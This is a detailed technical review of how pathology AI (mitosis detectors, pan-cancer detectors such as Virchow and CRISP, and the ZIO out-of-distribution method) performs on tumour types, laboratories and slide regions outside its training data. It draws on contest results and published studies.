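The weighted sum therefore applies within a single organ too. Suppose a developer tests colon software only on adenocarcinoma and normal tissue, and the software is 95% accurate on both. In the Berlin collection, those two categories made up 47.7% of colon slides. Accuracy across all the colon slides could be from 45% to 98%, and polyps account for most of that uncertainty.

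To avoid such gaps, Homeyer and colleagues suggest collecting every relevant case from several laboratories over a period such as a year. They also recommend reporting results separately for important subsets. The US Food and Drug Administration expects test sets for this kind of software to represent "the entire spectrum of challenging cases" within the intended use.

The defence is strongest for software that pathologists use after making a diagnosis. Developers of a tool that grades prostate cancer or predicts how a known tumour will respond to treatment can reasonably assume that the tumour type is correct. But the tool would still receive the wrong cases if the diagnosis were mistaken. Kahya and colleagues give the example of a tool for meningiomas, which should abstain if it receives a glioblastoma, a different kind of brain tumour.

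Human review also reduces the risk. In 2022, Homeyer and colleagues noted that pathologists had to make their own assessment alongside any AI result, so the software could be less robust than a fully automatic system. A pathologist who examines the whole slide may recognise a metastasis that the software has mislabelled. That protection is weaker if the laboratory uses the software to decide which slides get a full examination.

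## How much does mitosis detection worsen when the tumour type changes?

A mitosis detector trained on one tumour type usually does much worse on others. In the main experiment, seven detectors, each trained on a different tumour type, had an average F1 score of 0.73 on their own type and 0.49 on the others. Training on six types raised the average on the seventh to 0.67, close to the 0.72 of a detector trained on all seven. Some of the loss comes from differences between laboratories and scanners. These scores apply only to small regions that a pathologist selected.

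### Mitotic figures and their imposters

A mitotic figure is a dividing cell whose chromosomes have packed together and stain very dark. Their arrangement changes as the cell divides, and *MiDeSeC* (2025), a dataset of breast cancer images, lists four stages: prophase, metaphase, anaphase and telophase. In metaphase the chromosomes form a dark band across the cell, and in anaphase they separate into two bands.

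Many other small, dark things on a slide can be mistaken for dividing cells. Common examples include dying cells with shrunken nuclei, inflammatory cells, unusually dark tumour nuclei and the ink that staff use to mark the edge of a specimen. Melanomas also contain specks of brown pigment.

Pathologists count mitotic figures (dividing cells) because tumours with many of them tend to be more aggressive. They count within a fixed area of the hotspot, the part of the tumour that seems to have the most. The MIDOG contests use an area of two square millimetres, while *Mitotic Figures-Normal, Atypical, and Imposters* (2021), a guide for veterinary pathologists, gives 2.37. The count is often used to grade the tumour. For breast cancer, the Nottingham system combines it with how well the tumour forms tubules and how much its nuclei vary. A miscount can lead to needlessly harsh treatment or too little.

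Pathologists often disagree about individual cells, so an F1 score of 1 is not a realistic standard. In *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species*, Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues (2023) compared pathologists' labels from ordinary H&E slides with labels an expert made with the help of an antibody that marks dividing cells. Two experienced pathologists had F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.70, and a majority vote of three reached 0.76. Using the antibody raised the number of mitotic figures found by 15%. Most of the additional figures were borderline on the H&E image, often because they were out of focus or looked like dying cells.

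### From breast cancer to ten tumour types

The mitosis detection contests up to 2021 used only human breast cancer. The first, in 2012, took its training and test images from the same slides. MIDOG 2021 used four scanners for its training set and four for its test set, and two of the test scanners were not used in training, according to *A Subphase-Labeled Mitotic Dataset for AI-powered Cell Division Analysis*. The best F1 score in MIDOG 2021 was 0.748.

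MIDOG 2022 varied the tumour type. Nine teams competed on 100 test cases, ten from each of ten tumour types. The labelled training cases covered five types, of which only canine mast cell tumour, a skin cancer, was also in the test set. Melanoma was in both sets too, but its training images had no labels. The best F1 score was 0.764. The two contests' scores are only loosely comparable because their test sets differed, but good detectors trained on several tumour types evidently did not do drastically worse on new ones.

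Most published methods have not been tested this way. *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology* (Albahri, Kukuk and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 papers on detection methods from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 46 studied breast tissue. Nine tested a model on a dataset other than the one used in training, and only two deliberately kept a whole scanner, laboratory or dataset out of training. Researchers divided the data themselves in 42 papers, the most common approach.

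Scores vary widely with the kind of test. On TUPAC16, a breast cancer dataset, F1 scores ranged from 0.675 to 0.805 on the official split, from 0.736 to 0.95 on researchers' own splits, and from 0.642 to 0.83 for models trained on other datasets. The methods also differed, so the split may not explain all of the variation. Albahri and colleagues judged 83.3% of the papers they assessed to be at high risk of bias and none at low risk.

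### Seven detectors on seven tumour types

The most direct measurement comes from MIDOG++, a dataset of 503 cases covering seven tumour types, with 11,937 labelled mitotic figures. Aubreville and colleagues set aside 111 cases for testing, trained a separate detector for each tumour type, and ran every detector on the test cases of all seven types. Each detector was a RetinaNet, a standard network that draws a box around each suspected object and scores it. They trained each detector five times on different portions of the training data and averaged the results.

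| Trained on | Breast | Lung | Lympho-sarcoma | Mast cell | Neuro-endocrine | Soft tissue sarcoma | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast (human) | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Lung (dog) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Lymphosarcoma (dog) | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mast cell (dog) | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
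| Neuroendocrine (human) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Soft tissue sarcoma (dog) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Melanoma (human) | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| All seven types | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The detector trained on breast cancer had an F1 score of 0.71 on that type, but its scores on other types ranged from 0.26 on lymphosarcoma to 0.78 on melanoma. No one could have predicted either result from the 0.71 alone. A high score on one type also did not guarantee good scores on others. Of all the detectors, the one trained on mast cell tumours had the highest score on its own type (0.85) but the lowest average on the others (0.44).

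Transfer between tumour types also depended on the direction. The breast detector did well on melanoma, but the melanoma detector scored only 0.55 on breast cancer. Some results depended heavily on which part of the data a detector was trained on. The breast detector's score on lung cancer had a standard deviation of 0.16 over the five runs, compared with 0.01 on breast cancer.

Some tumour types were hard or easy for almost every detector. Many detectors failed on lymphosarcoma, probably because its cells are unusually small. Most did fairly well on melanomas, which grow in varied patterns that can resemble the other tumours. No detector had an F1 above 0.59 on neuroendocrine tumours, not even the one trained on them. These tumours have a median of only four mitotic figures per case, and a single miss lowers F1 more when there are fewer figures to find. Missing the only mitotic figure in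 an image gives an F1 of 0, while missing one of 100 gives 0.995.

### Training on several types

The team also trained detectors on six tumour types and tested each on the held-out seventh. The next table compares their scores with the average score of the six detectors each trained on only one of the other types, and with the score of the detector trained on all seven. It also gives average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and so does not depend on one threshold.

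| Test tumour | F1, one other type (average) | F1, six other types | F1, all seven types | Average precision, six other types | Average precision, all seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Lung | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lymphosarcoma | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mast cell | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Neuroendocrine | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
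| Soft tissue sarcoma | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Melanoma | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Models trained on six tumour types did much better than models trained on one. Leaving a tumour type out of training lowered its F1 by no more than 0.05 for every type except lymphosarcoma, one of the seven tested. Lymphosarcoma's F1 was 0.57 when it was left out and 0.73 when it was included.

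The threshold probably caused that gap. Average precision on lymphosarcoma was 0.71 without lymphosarcoma in training and 0.69 with it, so the detector ranked mitotic figures above other objects about equally well either way. The team chose each threshold using images of the training types, and a threshold that suits six other tumours may be wrong for lymphosarcoma. If so, a laboratory could recover much of the lost accuracy by resetting the threshold on some labelled lymphosarcoma cases.

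The choice of threshold does not explain most failures of the detectors trained on a single tumour type. The breast detector's average precision on lymphosarcoma was only 0.22, so no threshold would have made it work well there. Average precision was 0.47 over all pairs of different types, compared with 0.71 when the training and test types matched.

Training on several tumour types may have helped partly because it provided more cases, as well as more variety. A detector trained on one type learned from about 35 to 120 cases, while one trained on six types learned from about 270 to 360. A team could separate the two effects by comparing a detector trained on 120 breast cancers with one trained on 120 cases spread over six types, but the MIDOG++ experiment did not include this comparison.

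Aubreville and colleagues then ran the same detectors on the ten tumour types of the MIDOG 2022 test set. The detectors trained on six types did well on most of the ten but failed on astrocytoma, a brain tumour with few mitotic figures, where none scored above 0.47. The single-type detectors scored at most 0.48 on astrocytoma, and the one trained on lymphosarcoma scored 0.09. On lymphosarcoma in cats, most single-type detectors scored poorly, but the one trained on lymphosarcoma in dogs scored 0.62. Training on a related tumour can therefore help even if it comes from another species.

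### How much of the loss is due to the tumour?

Tumour type is confounded with laboratory, scanner and species in all of these tests. No tumour type in MIDOG++ comes from both humans and dogs, and most types come from a single laboratory and scanner. The breast detector did best on melanoma, mast cell tumours and neuroendocrine tumours, which were all scanned on scanner models that also appear in the breast data. It did worst on the three types from a scanner model absent from its training data.

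Two pairs of tumour types in MIDOG++ allow a fairer comparison. The canine lung tumours and lymphosarcomas all came from one laboratory in Vienna and were scanned with one scanner model. The human neuroendocrine tumours and melanomas all came from Utrecht and were also scanned with a single scanner model.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | F1 of the test type's own detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
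| Lung | Lymphosarcoma | 0.55 | 0.79 | −0.24 |
| Lymphosarcoma | Lung | 0.54 | 0.66 | −0.12 |
| Neuroendocrine | Melanoma | 0.73 | 0.82 | −0.09 |
| Melanoma | Neuroendocrine | 0.59 | 0.58 | +0.01 |

The average loss here is 0.11, less than half the 0.24 for all pairs of types. Tumour type therefore seems to matter by itself, but probably accounts for only part of the drop in the full table. Four comparisons are too few for a precise estimate, and the staining may still have differed within each pair.

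MIDOG 2022 provides more evidence that laboratories matter. Its organisers ran two RetinaNet detectors of their own, one trained only on human breast cancer and one on the contest's full training set. These are their F1 scores:

| Test tumour | Laboratory | Trained on breast only | Trained on several types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human melanoma | Utrecht | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Human colon carcinoma | Utrecht | 0.69 | 0.72 |
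| Human bladder carcinoma | Erlangen | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Human meningioma | Erlangen | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Human astrocytoma | Erlangen | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Canine mast cell tumour | Berlin | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Canine hemangiosarcoma (a blood vessel cancer) | Vienna | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Feline soft tissue sarcoma | Vienna | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Canine breast carcinoma | Vienna | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Feline lymphoma | Vienna | 0.08 | 0.66 |
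| All ten | | 0.513 | 0.714 |

The breast-only detector was almost as good as the more broadly trained one on human bladder, colon and skin tumours. Broader training raised F1 by an average of 0.42 on the four tumour types from Vienna and 0.05 on the other six. The broader training set included Vienna slides of two other canine tumour types, so that detector had already learned from the laboratory's staining. The organisers also varied the dye colours artificially when they trained it.

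Canine breast carcinoma is the closest match to the training tumour by organ, yet the breast-only detector scored 0.23 on it and 0.74 on human bladder cancer. The Vienna laboratory's preparation is a plausible cause, although the tumours themselves may also have contributed. The scanner model cannot fully explain the gap, because the bladder slides were scanned with the same model as the Vienna slides. Species cannot fully explain it either, because the detector did reasonably well on canine mast cell tumours from Berlin.

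The MIDOG papers differ on whether species matters. In the MIDOG++ paper, Aubreville and colleagues suggest that its effect may be negligible. But in the 2022 contest, teams' F1 scores were on average 0.06 lower on cat tumours than on dog tumours, and 0.05 lower on tumours with spindle-shaped cells than on tumours whose cells cluster together. The training set had no cats and no tumours with spindle-shaped cells. One of the two cat tumour types, soft tissue sarcoma, has spindle-shaped cells, so the two estimates partly measure the same thing.

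### Outside the hotspot

The tests described so far all used hotspots, chosen by a pathologist for their many mitotic figures and good image quality. MIDOG 2025 was the first of these contests to test detectors elsewhere on the slide. It used 122 cases from 12 tumour types, ten of which were in the 2022 test set. The organisers took three regions from almost every case: a hotspot, a random area of tissue and a "challenging" area that a pathologist had picked because it contained look-alikes of mitotic figures or faults such as folds and blur.

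The best overall F1 score was 0.740. Aubreville and colleagues report these averages for the teams:

| Region | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of detections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 0.805 | 0.682 | 0.735 | 0.195 |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.685 | 0.638 | 0.386 |
| Challenging | 0.400 | 0.662 | 0.479 | 0.600 |

The detectors found about two-thirds of the mitotic figures in every type of region, but their precision fell by half between hotspots and challenging regions. The paper describes this as a 208% increase in the false positive rate, meaning that the share of detections that were false rose from 0.195 to 0.600. The 208% figure does not mean that the number of false positives per square millimetre tripled.

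The difference matters because precision also depends on how many mitotic figures a region contains. Suppose a detector finds 14 of the 20 mitotic figures in a hotspot and raises three false alarms. Its precision is 14/17, or 0.82. In a region with three mitotic figures, the same detector might find two and again raise three false alarms, which would give a precision of 2/5, or 0.40. The challenging regions had the fewest mitotic figures and, by design, many imposters, and both probably lowered precision.

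A team's F1 score in hotspots was also a poor predictor of its score elsewhere on the slide. The correlation with scores in challenging regions was only 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.75), and with so few teams, the true relationship could be strong or absent.

Tumour type still made a large difference. Across all regions combined, the median team's F1 score ranged from 0.444 for human glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, to 0.808 for canine hemangiosarcoma. In challenging regions, it ranged from 0.010 for glioblastoma to 0.634 for feline lymphoma. The glioblastoma result is uncertain because the ten cases had only 36 mitotic figures in total, compared with 657 for feline lymphoma. The glioblastomas also came from a laboratory and scanner that were new to the contest, and their images had about twice the usual resolution.

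These results matter most for software that searches a whole slide and chooses the hotspot itself, because it could choose an area full of non-mitotic lookalikes. Aubreville and colleagues advise against using current detectors on whole slides without first validating them on whole slides or a wider range of regions.

### When F1 hides a wrong count

Pathologists need the software to count mitotic figures correctly, and F1 only partly measures that. *Metric discordance under MIDOG++ domain shift* (de Souza, 2026) repeated the held-out tumour tests with a similar RetinaNet detector. It compared F1 with the detector's total count as a percentage of the true number, and with calibration error, the average gap between the detector's scores and how often it was right. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 are mitotic figures.

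| Held-out tumour | F1 | Count as a percentage of the true number | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.794 | 93% | 0.064 |
| Soft tissue sarcoma | 0.772 | 113% | 0.082 |
| Mast cell | 0.710 | 60% | 0.083 |
| Breast | 0.690 | 74% | 0.037 |
| Neuroendocrine | 0.566 | 50% | 0.059 |
| Lymphosarcoma | 0.555 | 41% | 0.180 |
| Lung | 0.531 | 48% | 0.044 |

Mast cell tumours had a slightly higher F1 score than breast cancer but a larger undercount. Lung tumours had the lowest F1 score and the second-best calibration.

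Lymphosarcoma had by far the worst calibration. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, F1 and the count together imply that about 95% of the detections were right but that the software found only about 39% of the mitotic figures. When de Souza kept every detection that scored at least 0.05, the software found about 88% of the mitotic figures, and 44% of its detections were right. The software had therefore detected most of the mitotic figures but scored many of them below 0.5, which supports the idea that the threshold was wrong.

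An error of this size could change a tumour's grade. For example, a dog's lymphosarcoma with 120 mitotic figures in the standard area would be above the cut-off of 100 for grade 3. At 41% of the true number, the software would count about 49, which is below the cut-off of 60 for grade 2. This example is hypothetical, since de Souza did not test the effect on grades.

Changing the training method could also improve one measure while worsening another. de Souza trained a second set of detectors with a technique that discourages a network from learning which tumour group an image came from. On lung tumours, F1 rose from 0.531 to 0.596 and the count rose from 48% to 84% of the true number, but calibration error nearly doubled, from 0.044 to 0.081. On melanoma, calibration improved, but F1 fell and the count dropped from 93% to 67%. Repeating the training from different random starting points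 also changed whether the technique improved or worsened calibration on average. The study used only one family of detectors, so newer ones may behave differently.

A detector can still be useful when its counts are wrong. *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning* describes a counter trained only on a public breast cancer dataset and tested on 14,571 patient samples from seven cancer types. Patients with more detected mitotic figures per square millimetre had significantly worse outcomes in every type except colorectal cancer. This is good evidence of transfer and covers far more patients than any of the contests. But the study tests whether the software ranks patients usefully within a cancer type, which is easier than counting correctly. Software that missed half the mitotic figures in every tumour would still put the patients in the right order, but would give many of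 them the wrong grade under a system with fixed cut-offs.

### What broader training fixed

Training on more tumour types fixed most of the failure to recognise mitotic figures in new types, at least in hotspots. Bourgade, Balezo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Pan-Cancer Mitotic Figure Detection with YOLOv12*, raised scores further by training a newer detector on all seven MIDOG++ types. Compared with the original detector, also trained on all seven, F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on breast cancer, from 0.73 to 0.82 on lymphosarcoma and from 0.59 to 0.70 on neuroendocrine tumours. The new detector had trained on all three of these types, so the gains don't show that it transfers better to new ones.

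Foundation models may narrow the remaining gap between tumour types. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) adapted several of them by training a small number of extra weights inside each network. The most recent models performed almost as well on unseen tumour types as on familiar ones. However, they only had to classify cells that someone had already located, not find them among thousands of nuclei. In a second part of MIDOG 2025, where teams classified confirmed mitotic figures as normal or abnormal, accuracy still differed significantly between tumour types.

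Detectors with broader training still need their threshold checked on each new tumour type, as the lymphosarcoma counts show. They also still produce false alarms outside hotspots. Bourgade and colleagues' detector, which came second in MIDOG 2025, had an F1 score of 0.801 on the contest's hotspot-only preliminary test and 0.722 on the final test, which also included other regions. The two tests had different tumour types, which may explain part of the drop.

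Their training data included two sets of fully labelled whole slides, and ten of the 14 teams in the final ranking used the same two sets. These slides show plenty of tissue outside the hotspot, but only from canine breast and mast cell tumours. The detectors probably learned little from them about the non-dividing cells that look like dividing ones around a human glioblastoma or lung cancer.

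## Do cancer detectors and classifiers work on tumour types they were not trained on?

Cancer detectors often work on tumour types that are missing from their labelled training data. In the best test so far, a detector trained on six organs ranked cancers above other cases about as well in organs for which it had no labels as in those six. There is much less evidence that models can name subtypes or predict mutations in new tumour types. Most published results are AUCs, which do not show whether a threshold chosen on one tumour type works on another.

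### From one cancer to 18 others

In the first large test, *Deep learning-based cross-classifications reveal conserved spatial behaviors within tumor histological images*, Noorbakhsh, Farahmand and colleagues (2020) trained a separate detector for each of 19 cancer types in TCGA, then ran each one on the other 18. They used only frozen sections, because TCGA has very few permanent slides of normal tissue. Each detector was a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and the team trained only its final layers. During training, every patch from a tumour slide was labelled as tumour, even if it showed normal tissue. A slide's score was the share of its patches that the detector classified as tumour.

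On new slides of their own cancer type, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.995. When they were tested on other types, the average across the 342 pairs of training and test types was 0.88, and 300 pairs were above 0.80. *A semi-supervised learning approach with consistency regularization for tumor histopathological images analysis* later repeated the test on a somewhat different selection of tumours and got an average of 0.893.

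As in mitosis detection, transfer between two tumour types could work much better in one direction than the other. A detector trained on the most common kidney cancer had an AUC above 0.90 on bladder cancer, but a detector trained on bladder cancer had an AUC below 0.65 on that kidney cancer. Almost every detector did well on bladder, breast and uterine cancers, where average AUCs were 0.97 or 0.98. Detectors trained on liver or pancreatic cancer did poorly on most other types.

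Transfer was harder when the slides also came from a different source. On lung cancer slides from CPTAC, the detectors trained on TCGA lung cancers still had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.98. For detectors trained on other organs, the average AUC fell from 0.85 on TCGA to 0.75 on CPTAC for lung adenocarcinoma, and from 0.90 to 0.73 for lung squamous cell carcinoma.

The task was also easier than routine laboratory work. The normal slides showed tissue from next to a tumour, so the test included no benign tumours and few of the other conditions that can be mistaken for cancer.

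A smaller experiment suggests that the arrangement of tissue may transfer better than the appearance of single cells. Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained a model to classify individual nuclei in breast cancer images. Its AUC was between 0.93 and 0.98 on breast nuclei but 0.56 on colorectal nuclei, barely better than guessing. The colorectal images covered only eight small regions, so this result is tentative.

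### Virchow and rare cancers

Foundation models made it practical to build one detector for many cancers. Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues describe such a detector in *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection* (2024). They used Virchow as the encoder and trained an aggregator on 35,387 specimens or tissue blocks, each labelled only as containing cancer or not. They tested the detector on nine common and seven rare cancers. Other hospitals had sent about half of the test specimens to Memorial Sloan Kettering for a second opinion.

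The AUC was 0.950 overall and 0.937 on rare cancers, meaning those with fewer than 15 new cases per 100,000 people a year in the US. A rare cancer can still appear in the training data, so a stricter test is tissue from the cervix, testis, and head and neck, which neither the encoder nor the aggregator was trained on. About a fifth of the test specimens contained such tissue. The AUC on cervical cancer was 0.875. It was even lower on bone cancer, at 0.841, although bone is not among the tissues described as new, so unfamiliar tissue cannot be the only reason for a low score.

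The detector also recognised lymphoma in prostate and lymph node tissue, although its training included no blood or lymphatic cancers. This transfer is difficult because lymphomas look quite different from carcinomas. On two of four lymphoma variants, the detector did better than the specialised products of Paige, which employed many of the authors. These variants are so rare that the comparison has little statistical power.

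Paige's specialised products still performed slightly better than the general detector in their ordinary use. Paige Prostate had an AUC of 0.995 on its own test set, compared with 0.980 for the general detector. It was trained on 66,713 tissue blocks, while the general detector's training included only 2,829 prostate samples.

Newer models were trained on even more tissue. Virchow2's training slides came from 225,401 patients, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. *Deep Learning Image Processing Models in Dermatopathology* describes a Paige cancer detector built on Virchow2 as working on any organ without retraining. The detector's training data cover more than 40 tissue types. That breadth probably helps, but it leaves fewer tissues outside the training data on which to test the claim.

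### CRISP: labels from six organs

The most detailed evidence comes from CRISP, a foundation model for the frozen sections that surgeons rely on during operations. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues built it in two stages, as described in *A clinical-grade universal foundation model for intraoperative pathology* (2025).

The researchers first adapted Virchow2 to frozen tissue, using 81,667 unlabelled slides from three Chinese hospitals and TCGA. They left Virchow2's weights unchanged and trained only added weights, about 0.3% of the total. They then kept this adapted encoder unchanged and trained an aggregator to detect cancer, using 1,573 labelled slides from Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center in Guangzhou. Those slides came from six parts of the body: brain, breast, head and neck, lung, ovary and thyroid.

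The external test covered 10,780 slides from 5,867 cases at five other hospitals. The paper's figure of 13,851 slides is for the whole experiment, including the training slides. More than half of the external cases had no cancer, so the test could measure false alarms far better than one based on TCGA. The AUC was 0.990 on new slides from the training hospital and between 0.953 and 0.973 on the three external groups.

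Nanfang Hospital, also in Guangzhou, supplied the most external cases. Comparing organs within this one hospital separates the effect of a new organ from the effect of a new laboratory. The last column gives the specificity when the threshold is low enough to find 95% of the cancers.

| Organ | Labels in training | Cases | Cancers | AUC | Specificity at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
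| Breast | yes | 682 | 169 | 0.983 | 0.922 |
| Brain | yes | 669 | 587 | 0.961 | 0.744 |
| Lung | yes | 561 | 413 | 0.965 | 0.858 |
| Head and neck | yes | 293 | 73 | 0.921 | 0.541 |
| Thyroid | yes | 206 | 78 | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| Ovary | yes | 119 | 27 | 0.994 | 0.978 |
| Lymph node | no | 241 | 48 | 0.956 | 0.715 |
| Colon and rectum | no | 146 | 69 | 0.980 | 0.857 |
| Cervix | no | 77 | 20 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
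| Skin | no | 56 | 15 | 0.925 | 0.415 |
| Soft tissue | no | 50 | 14 | 0.974 | 0.861 |
| Bile duct | no | 35 | 8 | 0.981 | 0.889 |
| Liver | no | 25 | 11 | 0.955 | 0.571 |

The average AUC was 0.966 for the six organs with labels and 0.964 for the seven without. The table omits organs with fewer than eight cancers. It also omits a mixed group of other organs, which had an AUC of 0.934. The gap was a little wider at Zhongshan People's Hospital, where the average among organs with at least five cancers was 0.975 with labels and 0.959 without.

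This is strong evidence that a detector can rank cases well in organs for which it has no labels. The evidence is weaker for individual organs. The perfect AUC for the pleura, the lining of the lungs, is based on only nine cancers across all five hospitals, and the pancreas had only seven. All five hospitals are also in the same province as the training hospital.

### What "unseen" means

The aggregator had no labelled examples from the "unseen" organs, but the encoder had already processed images of them. Two of the hospitals that supplied slides for adapting the encoder had lymph node specimens from 991 patients. One of them also had specimens from every other unseen organ in the table, though sometimes only a few. Even before this adaptation, Virchow2 had been trained on a wide range of tissues.

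CRISP therefore shows that labels from six organs can be enough for a model to work on other organs when its encoder has already been trained on images of them. It does not test an organ that was missing from every stage of training. Virchow's result on cervical cancer is closer to that test, but the two studies used different kinds of slides and cases, so the gap between their scores could have several causes.

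Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of aggregator on unmodified Virchow2 and on their adapted version. At Nanfang Hospital, adapting the encoder raised the average AUC by 0.014 for the six labelled organs and by 0.032 for the seven unlabelled ones. Unlabelled images of an organ may therefore partly make up for missing labels. However, the adaptation also trained the encoder on frozen tissue, which may have mattered more in organs without labels. A team could separate the two explanations by adapting the encoder again without any colon slides, for example, and then testing it on colon cancer.

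A test on a new organ can also include tumour types from the training data. Surgeons often send lymph nodes for examination during breast and thyroid operations to check whether the cancer has spread. The aggregator was trained on labelled examples of both cancers, so finding them in a lymph node tests it on new surrounding tissue more than on a new tumour type.

Zhao and colleagues report an AUC of 0.983 for rare cancers, which they define as those with fewer than 40,000 new US cases a year. But this group includes brain and ovarian cancers, which were in the labelled training set. These two made up 681 (90%) of the 758 external cancers from the six named rare sites. For rare tumours in organs without labels, the AUC was still above 0.95, though this is based on only about 100 cancers.

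### Subtypes and mutations

Cancer detectors transfer well partly because the possible answers, cancer or no cancer, are the same in every organ. Subtypes differ between organs, so a model that distinguishes the subtypes of kidney cancer has no correct answer for a breast tumour. Researchers can test whether a subtype classifier transfers only where organs share categories, as Dolezal and colleagues did with adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

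Within a single organ, naming a tumour's subtype is also harder than detecting the tumour. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained models to tell subtypes apart in ten organs, the average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.995 for separating tumour from normal tissue. The AUC was 0.98 for kidney subtypes but 0.60 for brain subtypes. Modern encoders do better, but a model with a high AUC can still make many errors. CRISP had an average AUC of 0.960 for ovarian tumour subtypes at outside hospitals, but its balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged across categories, was 0.790.

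Mutations are even harder to predict, because a change in one gene may have little visible effect. Noorbakhsh and colleagues tried to predict mutations in TP53, a gene that is damaged in many cancers. They used breast, lung, stomach, colon and bladder cancers, in which the mutation is common enough to provide examples for training and testing. Training only the final layers of the network gave AUCs between 0.56 and 0.66, so they trained the whole network instead.

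| Task | AUC on the same cancer | AUC on other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour or normal (19 cancers) | 0.995 on average | 0.88 on average |
| TP53 mutated or not (5 cancers) | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.72 |

The models that predict TP53 mutation performed almost as well on other cancers as on the ones they were trained on, but their performance was weak on both. Noorbakhsh and colleagues consider it too poor for practical use, though the results suggest that the mutation has some visible effects that several cancers share.

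The lung-trained and bladder-trained models also agreed more on bladder cancer, where their patch scores had a correlation of 0.34, than on lung cancer, where it was 0.04. A model may predict a mutation from features that accompany it, such as fast growth. Those associations can differ between organs, so success in one cancer is a poor guide to success in another. For a mutation that occurs mainly in one cancer, there may be too few positive cases in other cancers to test transfer.

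### Flagging a diagnosis the model cannot give

Out-of-distribution detection could catch tumours that match none of a classifier's diagnoses. The detector that Kahya and colleagues tested, called ZIO, needs no training of its own. It relies on a foundation model that converts both slides and written descriptions into lists of numbers, so that a slide and a matching description get similar lists. For a classifier that recognises two lung cancers, it works as follows:

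1. For each cancer, ZIO puts several names for it into template sentences, such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma". The foundation model turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and ZIO averages the lists.
2. ZIO does the same with one example slide of each cancer.
3. It averages the text list and the image list, giving each equal weight, and scales the result to length 1. This is the prototype w for that cancer.
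4. The foundation model turns a new slide into a list z, also of length 1. ZIO multiplies z and each prototype number by number and adds up the products, which gives their cosine similarity. The slide's score is the higher of its two similarities: s = max(z·w₁, z·w₂).
5. If s is below a threshold, ZIO flags the slide as unfamiliar. The threshold is the value at which 95% of slides showing the two lung cancers pass.

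Kahya and colleagues used more than 14,700 slides from five public sources across all their experiments. These results come from CPTAC alone, so the lung cancers and the other tumours belong to the same collection:

| Tumour that ZIO should flag | AUC | Share wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma (brain) | 0.989 | 4.9% |
| Colon cancer | 0.987 | 6.4% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.966 | 18.9% |
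| Breast cancer | 0.951 | 25.1% |
| Uterine cancer | 0.937 | 37.7% |

ZIO accepted more than a third of the uterine cancers, despite an AUC of 0.937. The team had classed uterine cancer as very different from lung cancer and expected it to be easier to flag than the breast, colon and pancreatic tumours. Most uterine cancers are adenocarcinomas, which may explain the result, but ZIO also accepted 34.1% of TCGA's melanomas, which are not adenocarcinomas.

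The results also depend on the foundation model and the example slide. With a foundation model that analyses patches separately, ZIO accepted 80% of the colon cancers instead of 6.4%. The figures in the table are averages over 30 random choices of example slides. For uterine cancer, the share accepted had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across those choices, so a hospital that happened to pick a poor example could get considerably worse results than the average.

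ZIO still did much better than the 40 other methods in the comparison. A common method, which flags slides when the classifier's highest probability is low, accepted 79% of the pancreatic cancers, and one of the stronger alternatives accepted 51%. But the comparison may have favoured ZIO, because the other methods depended on a classifier designed for pictures, which the team had adapted to work on lists of numbers.

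Rare brain tumours were a harder test. Kahya and colleagues tested whether ZIO would accept seven rare types and flag 118 other types. It wrongly accepted 28% of the slides from those 118.

The tests also don't show how often ZIO would flag ordinary lung cancers from a new laboratory, because the team set the threshold using the lung cancers in the test collection itself. Another laboratory's staining could lower the scores and cause many more false flags. Kahya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pocevičiūtė and colleagues, which found that existing detectors did not generalize well to slides from outside sources.

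A model can still be right about an unfamiliar slide. CRISP detected colon cancer well without any labelled colon slides, so flagging every colon specimen would discard many correct answers. Out-of-distribution detection is more useful for a subtype classifier when the correct subtype is not among its possible outputs.

### Why a fixed threshold may still fail

A detector can have a high AUC in a new organ and still need a different threshold there. If benign skin lesions typically score 0.6 and colon cancers 0.5, a threshold low enough to detect most colon cancers would also flag most benign skin lesions, even if the AUC is high in both organs.

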